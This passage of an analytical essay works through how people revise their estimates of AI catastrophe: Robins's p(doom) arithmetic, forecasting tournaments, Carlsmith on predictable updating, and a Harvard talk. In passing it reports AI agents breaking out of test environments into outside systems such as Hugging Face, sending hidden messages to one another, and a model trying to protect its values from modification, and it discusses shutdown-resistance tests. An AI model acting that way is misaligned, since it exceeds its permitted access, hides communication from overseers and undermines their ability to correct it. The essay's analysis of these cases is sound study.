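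He merged two of the eleven claims because they were so similar, and he gave no probability for the claim that worrying about doom is bad reasoning. That left nine probabilities, three of which changed. The last column of the table, calculated from his numbers, shows how far each change would have moved the inside view if the other figures had stayed the same.

| Claim | 2025 | 2026 | His reason for the change | Effect on inside view |
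|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% | Agents improved enormously, and AI made breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science | +4.4 points |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% | Smarter models still hacked outside systems and sent hidden messages to one another, and Robins had become more doubtful about objective morality | +4.4 points |
| People will spot a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% | Danger appeared gradually, through incidents that made companies and officials pay attention | −3.5 points |

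He left the other six where they were:

- AI can't go far beyond human intelligence (1%).
- AI won't be a physical threat (1%).
- AI won't try to conquer the universe (25%).
- Aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem (20%).
- Once people have solved alignment, they will enjoy peace (80%).
- Unaligned superintelligence will spare humanity (1%).

Robins's inside-view estimate rose from 37.5% to 42.2%, nearly all because he became more confident that AGI will arrive by 2040. The agents' misconduct added only about 0.2 percentage points, because it made him doubt that clever systems will be good but also made him think people will get useful warnings.

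The bigger change was in how he allowed for other people's opinions. In 2025 he had multiplied the inside view by three factors:

- 0.75, because past predictions of doom had all been wrong.
- 0.2, because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny.
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials seemed unconcerned.

The product of Robins's factors is 0.09, so they would have reduced even an inside view of 100% to 9%, as a commenter pointed out at the time. Robins called them Bayes factors, but he multiplied the probability by them, and a Bayes factor should multiply the odds. Applied to the odds, the same factors would have reduced 37.5% to 5.1%. Before any of the 2026 incidents, he had already changed the factors during a debate and arrived at 8%, according to notes for an episode of Shapira's show.

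In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* he drops two of the three factors. He now thinks that most past prophets of doom were cranks, and that nuclear weapons are the only other case in which leading experts warned that their own field might end humanity. He adds that humanity's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to look back on an extinction. He calls his earlier trust in insiders naive, since companies may see a risk and race ahead anyway. Over 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a July 2026 statement calling for government help to pace development.

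He kept some deference to superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, their median estimate was 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins now gave that figure 60% of the weight and his own view 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He says he had given the superforecasters 80% weight the year before. He lowered it partly because they had badly underestimated AI progress. For example, they had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which it did.

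Robins's new inside view would have given 3.8% with his old discount, and his old inside view would have given 15.5% with the new one. His revised beliefs about AI account for between 0.4 and 1.9 of the 14 percentage points by which his estimate rose, and the changed discount accounts for the rest. Robins also calls the increase from new evidence modest. He changed the discount partly in response to events, since he mentions the warnings from inside the companies, but he thinks he should never have deferred to insiders so much.

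The 17.42% depends just as heavily on his choice of average. He notes that he could have combined the two views logarithmically. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same 60% weight gives 4.9%, one and a half percentage points above his 2025 estimate. He calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary and says his error bars are wide in both directions.

Hubinger's figure also covers more than extinction. About 9 of the 42 percentage points in his inside view come from futures in which AI does what its makers want and things still go badly, for instance through a permanent dictatorship. Commenting on the 2025 post, the forecaster Peter Wildeford put the chance of doom at 20–30% but the chance of literal extinction below 5%. Anyone comparing his p(doom) with Hubinger's figure would therefore get the direction of their disagreement wrong.

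### Whether the incidents are evidence about extinction

A sceptic can accept everything that happened in July 2026 and conclude only that the companies had contained their agents badly, partly through mistakes that engineers can correct. The Claude models that got into outside systems were working in test environments run by other firms. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and mistakes in setting up the environments contributed, according to Eastern Eye.

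This explains how the agents got out, but not why they carried on after that. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the same companies would have to contain much stronger systems. Anthropic found that it was struggling to check new training environments as fast as it created them, and it froze and rebuilt part of that process. Robins's experience suggests that people can reasonably see this as either a sign of carelessness or the kind of early failure that developers learn from.

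Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, attributes much apparent misconduct to the ordinary effects of training. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he discussed an Anthropic experiment in which a model tried to protect its values from modification, and said Anthropic had arguably trained it to do so. As in 2019, he expected researchers to see problems coming, though he allowed for some risk when AI first becomes able to take over. He spoke before the July incidents, so he did not address them directly. Wiblin objected that good behaviour by current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones; if so, the same applies to bad behaviour.

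The most general objection is that nobody knows how to get from observed misconduct to a probability of extinction. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this with COVID, where epidemiologists could measure the hospitalisation rate, the severity of cases and the number they ultimately wanted, the infection fatality rate. Researchers can measure how often models deceive people or alignment techniques fail, but these measurements do not give an estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone.

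Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly argues that analysts should judge demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. It offers as a model the scientists who feared in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, found that it could not, and the test went ahead three years later. The example supports taking such a claim seriously until someone has done the calculation. No such calculation can be done for AI, so the probability is unknown and can't be assumed to be low.

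Hubinger's worry is recursive self-improvement, so an argument that it is far off is more relevant to his estimate than any argument about July. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that some systems now improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. He argues that this is far from a self-sustaining process, and compares it with attempts to make life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but nobody has got them to sustain one another. He therefore expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the major advances in AI that need new ideas.

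The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI research is already a working process. Companies can hand one part at a time to AI while people do the rest, and progress might become dangerously fast long before AI does all the work. Klainerman makes a stronger point when he says that proving theorems quickly does not show that a system can invent new concepts, but Pachocki thinks AI only has to surpass people in enough respects to become very dangerous.

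It is hard to find anyone who published a low percentage and then repeated it after July. Most doubters refuse to put a number on the risk at all. Yann LeCun still calls such percentages gut feelings, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) in August that the risk was "not zero". She declined to give a number because estimates were "just guessing", according to Basir's *Can AI cause human extinction?* (2026). Her position had apparently not changed since she signed the 2023 extinction statement.

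Superforecasters' estimates remain low, with a median of 0.1% by 2030 and 2.4% by 2100 for the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Robins notes that these medians were higher than in earlier waves of the same survey, so even this group may have become slightly more worried. But the survey closed on 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show how superforecasters reacted to the break-in.

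## How much estimates should and do move on new evidence

Dan Hendrycks raised his estimate from about 20% to above 80% between 2021 and 2023. Liam Robins raised his by about 0.2 percentage points in response to the agents' misconduct in 2026. Whether either change was reasonable depends on how strong the evidence was. Using probability theory, we can calculate how strong it would have to be to justify each change.

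### Today's estimate as an average of later ones

Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance, and researchers are about to test whether AI agents resist being switched off. The person thinks agents would resist in 80% of the worlds where a catastrophe is coming and in 40% of the worlds where none is. Of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 are heading for catastrophe, and agents resist in 80 of them. They also resist in 360 of the other 900.

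If the agents resist, the person is in one of those 440 worlds, 80 of which end badly, so the estimate should rise to 18%. If they don't resist, 20 of the remaining 560 worlds end badly, so the estimate should fall to 3.6%.

Before the test, there is a 44% chance that the person's estimate will rise to 18% and a 56% chance that it will fall to 3.6%. The weighted average is 10%, the estimate they started with. This is true of any evidence, because a test only sorts the same 1,000 worlds into groups. So anyone who expects their estimate to be higher on average after the test should raise it now.

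The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. In the example it is 80% ÷ 40% = 2. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Doubling them gives 2 to 9, or 18%.

Raising an estimate from 5% to 50% moves the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, which takes evidence 19 times as likely in worlds heading for catastrophe as in other worlds. For example, agents would have to resist in 95% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and only 5% of the others. Four independent results as strong as the original test would raise an estimate from 5% to 46%, and a fifth would raise it to 63%. Most AI news is much weaker evidence than that, because agents would fairly often escape from a badly built test environment even in worlds that turn out fine.

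### People who can foresee their own alarm

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) applied this rule to people who become more worried whenever a better AI system comes out. Someone who was surprised by how good GPT-4 was learned something from it. But a person who expected that, and expects better models to follow, can foresee being alarmed again and so should already be more worried.

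Joe Carlsmith imagines a person in 2023 who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But because they can only picture the model vaguely, they guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise their estimate to only 20%, which gives 18% overall. When the model arrives as predicted, they jump to 50%, even though they have learned little except how the danger feels up close.

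Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake with his 2021 estimate of 5%. Combined with his 65% chance that dangerously capable systems would exist by 2070, it implied that he would put the risk at about 8% once they existed. He realised he expected to be more frightened than that.

This argument assumes that the later, more frightened judgment will be the better one. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person with a flying phobia, who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply when they board but has no reason to raise it beforehand. On AI, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and he adds that someone who defers to a more frightened future self must also defer to a calmer one.

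The rule also limits how far people can expect their estimates to move. If someone at 5% thought they had a 60% chance of later reaching 10%, those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future estimates to 6%, so 5% would be too low. Nobody should give more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will ever grow x-fold. Carlsmith applies this to the sceptic David Thorstad's figure of one in five million. Anyone who holds it should give no more than a 1 in 50,000 chance that any evidence, including impressive later models, will ever raise it to 1%. (Thorstad doubts that estimating AI risk makes sense at all, which may matter more to him than the number.) Likewise, a person at 99.99%, like Yampolskiy, should give no more than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

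People can still predict which way an estimate is more likely to move. In the shutdown test, the 10% estimate was more likely to fall than to rise, but a rise would have been larger. Carlsmith thinks people who consider catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried, so becoming steadily more worried is a sign that something is wrong with their earlier estimate.

He allows an exception, which he got from Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. They expect to pass that point without seeing a sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. A person who thinks AGI likely but not certain, and probably survivable, is in the same position, and should expect to worry a little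 more as AGI approaches. But if the people in the boat jump to 50% when no sign appears, the 10% they first gave for a waterfall being deadly was wrong.

A reader pointed out in the discussion under *Predictable updating about AI risk* that regular swings break the rule too. Someone at 20% should expect at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and someone at 30% at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%. Ten round trips should therefore happen less than 0.5% of the time. For the swings between 33% and 66% that Paul Christiano admitted to, the chance of ten round trips is about one in a million, but he never claimed that those swings were responses to evidence. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of what they know in mind at once. If so, readers can learn very little from a published change that is smaller than a person's usual swings.

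### Four months of argument

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out how much people change their forecasts when they hear opposing arguments. From June to October, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

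Accuracy was difficult to reward because forecasts about extinction take so long to check, a problem that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had called "slow accuracy feedback" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The organisers therefore also paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts, which could be checked at once. They hoped this skill would be an early sign of reliable judgment about the distant future.

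According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts and superforecasters to combine their knowledge and forecasting skill and converge on good predictions. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ended at 3%, and the superforecasters' at 0.38%. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction by 2100 as if it won't. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's estimates.

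Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, with little risk of being proved wrong about 2100. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. That pattern can also be explained without bias, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is very powerful should give low numbers for 2030 and high ones for 2100.

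The most worried participants also overestimated how worried the others were. They may have been judging by the people around them, since 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. This pattern might come from a general sense of how fragile the world is, since evidence about AI would not explain it.

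The tournament may still have been a poor test of persuasion. Participants who commented on the results said that replies to their forecasts could take more than a week, that many notes were hasty, and that they knew most teammates only by anonymous usernames. One wanted to set up calls to discuss disagreements. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

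### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more conversation. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk and eleven who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried expert for 31.

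| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. The result is more striking because it came in the weeks just after GPT-4's release, when Hinton went public with his fears. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

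The groups then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether the evaluation organisation METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to this would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 points. This is consistent with the averaging rule, because each group can expect the evidence to move the other's estimate towards its own while expecting no change, on average, in its own estimate.

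The expected change in an estimate can be small even when an unlikely event would change it a lot. Sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, especially of AI seeking power, but theoretical arguments did not persuade them. The questions whose answers would most change the worried experts' estimates were mostly about progress in alignment research. A result that changed one group's estimates would therefore often leave the other's unchanged.

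Each group could summarise the other's case fairly well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main problem. A commenter did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the worried experts' own case, that survival requires many things to go right. The groups also agree that powerful AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88%.

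They disagree much more about what happens after that. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried experts gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The two groups' estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were more than a hundredfold apart, but their estimates were close for a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years. The median probability of extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that period was 40% among the worried experts and 30% among the sceptics.

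Part of the remaining disagreement comes from what each group treats as normal. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the observation that other species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. A single news story about AI is unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

Both groups also found it informative whether their own peers would change their minds. Learning from a colleague's revision can be reasonable, especially if the colleague has seen something new. But if ten people revise their estimates because of the same incident, then revise again because the other nine did, they count that incident several times. Public estimates could rise a lot this way on very little evidence.

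### Who was right about AI progress

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
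| Score on the MMLU benchmark of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on the QuALITY reading benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who had trusted both groups equally about the pace of AI should now favour the experts. The strongest result alone gives odds of nearly 4 to 1, which is probably closer to the right answer than the roughly 65 to 1 from multiplying all four ratios. Multiplying treats the results as independent, but they all reflect the same general progress.

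That is evidence about pace and only indirectly about danger. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, because the experts did worse on other questions. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than simple forecasts that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. People's accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their long-term estimates of risk, so the results do not show whether optimists or pessimists about extinction deserve more trust.

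A superforecaster who was surprised by the pace of AI could reasonably keep a low estimate of the risk if it was based on doubt that powerful AI would lead to mass death, but keeping it would be harder to justify if it was based on expecting slow progress. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel considered a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow.

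The next large batch of forecasting questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### An hour at Harvard

A much shorter exposure to the arguments changed people's views more. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who had collected counterarguments in advance, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure how persuasive he had been.

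The comparison uses matched anonymous answers from 89 people who completed the survey both before and after. The question asked how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment would be if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

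| How much people had heard about the topic before | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The experts' fall comes from two people, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. The rest of the pattern fits the averaging rule in one respect, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn from them.

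It is less obvious that the newcomers were right to change their estimates. They had chosen to attend a talk with that title, so they could guess which side the speaker would take. A careful listener would therefore raise their estimate only if the arguments were better than expected, and lower it if they were worse. If newcomers had judged this well on average, we might expect some of them to leave less worried, but none did. They all heard the same talk, so its arguments may have been better than every newcomer expected. One event can't distinguish this from ordinary persuasion, but repeating the survey at several events, including some with a sceptical speaker, could.

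People's confidence in their answers also rose, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of genuine updating. But a persuasive speaker can make people surer whether or not the argument is sound. They acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt pressure to report a higher number after the talk, which anonymity reduces but doesn't remove. They did not survey the audience again later, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

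### Whether large public revisions were updates

For each change of estimate, the table gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence would need to have if the person had simply updated on it. "Against" means that the evidence would have to be more likely if no catastrophe were coming than if one were.

| Who | Change | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 project | 0.10% to 0.12% | 1.2 |
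| Worried experts in the 2023 project | 25% to 20% | 1.3 against |
| Harvard audience, mean | 50.5% to 56.9% | 1.3 |
| Carlsmith | 5% to more than 10% | More than 2.1 |
| Robins | 3.38% to 17.42% | 6 |
| Hendrycks | About 20% to above 80% | More than 16 |
| Dalrymple | 40–50% to 5–8% | 8 to 19 against |

The large revisions are not necessarily surprising. They took place over months or years. People who change their minds a lot are also more likely to announce it, whereas the tournament and the 2023 project included people whose estimates did not change. If thousands of people follow AI, a few should raise their estimates tenfold even if they all follow the rule perfectly. But a single incident or product release would rarely justify a ratio of 10 or more, so the largest revisions need either a lot of accumulated evidence or another explanation.

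The obvious explanation for the changes in estimates is that people changed their whole picture of how AI works and where it leads. Bayes' rule applies to someone who has already worked out what each possibility implies, and nobody has done this for AI. People who notice a mistake in their reasoning should correct their estimate at once, even if little has happened in the world. Carlsmith recommends saying "oops". He imagines someone who is pressed for the chance that the next US president will be a potato, says one in 10^50, and a moment later prefers one in 10^40. The second estimate is ten billion times the first, but nobody would conclude that the person had received strong new evidence in between.

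If this is what happened, estimates should sometimes change without new evidence, following a change in some general belief. Several cases fit. Carlsmith realised soon after publishing his 5% estimate that it was too low, although he says he may also have had some new evidence. Most of the rise in Robins's estimate came from deciding to defer less to other people. Dalrymple had known for years that language models learn from human writing, and he mainly changed his mind about what that implied, though his conversations with the models of 2025 were new to him.

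Hinton's change looks more like an ordinary update. He had believed that brains learned better than computers. If that were true, his brain-like methods would probably not have failed in large networks, and PaLM would probably not have been able to explain jokes. He had given no earlier number, so we can't check whether he moved by the right amount. Hendrycks gave two numbers, but we can't tell which explanation fits him without a fuller account of his reasons.

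How much other people should learn from a revised estimate depends on why it changed. If a fact prompted the revision, they can examine that fact and decide how much to change their own estimates. Only people who made the same mistake have reason to follow a revision that corrects a flaw in someone's reasoning.

The second explanation can be used to excuse any change. People can guard against this by writing down in advance what they would believe if a particular event happened, as the participants in the 2023 project did for events up to 2030. The sceptics said then that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would change their estimates. Asking the same eleven people again, now that agents have broken into Hugging Face, would show whether they count the break-in as such a demonstration, and whether their estimates change as much as they said they would.
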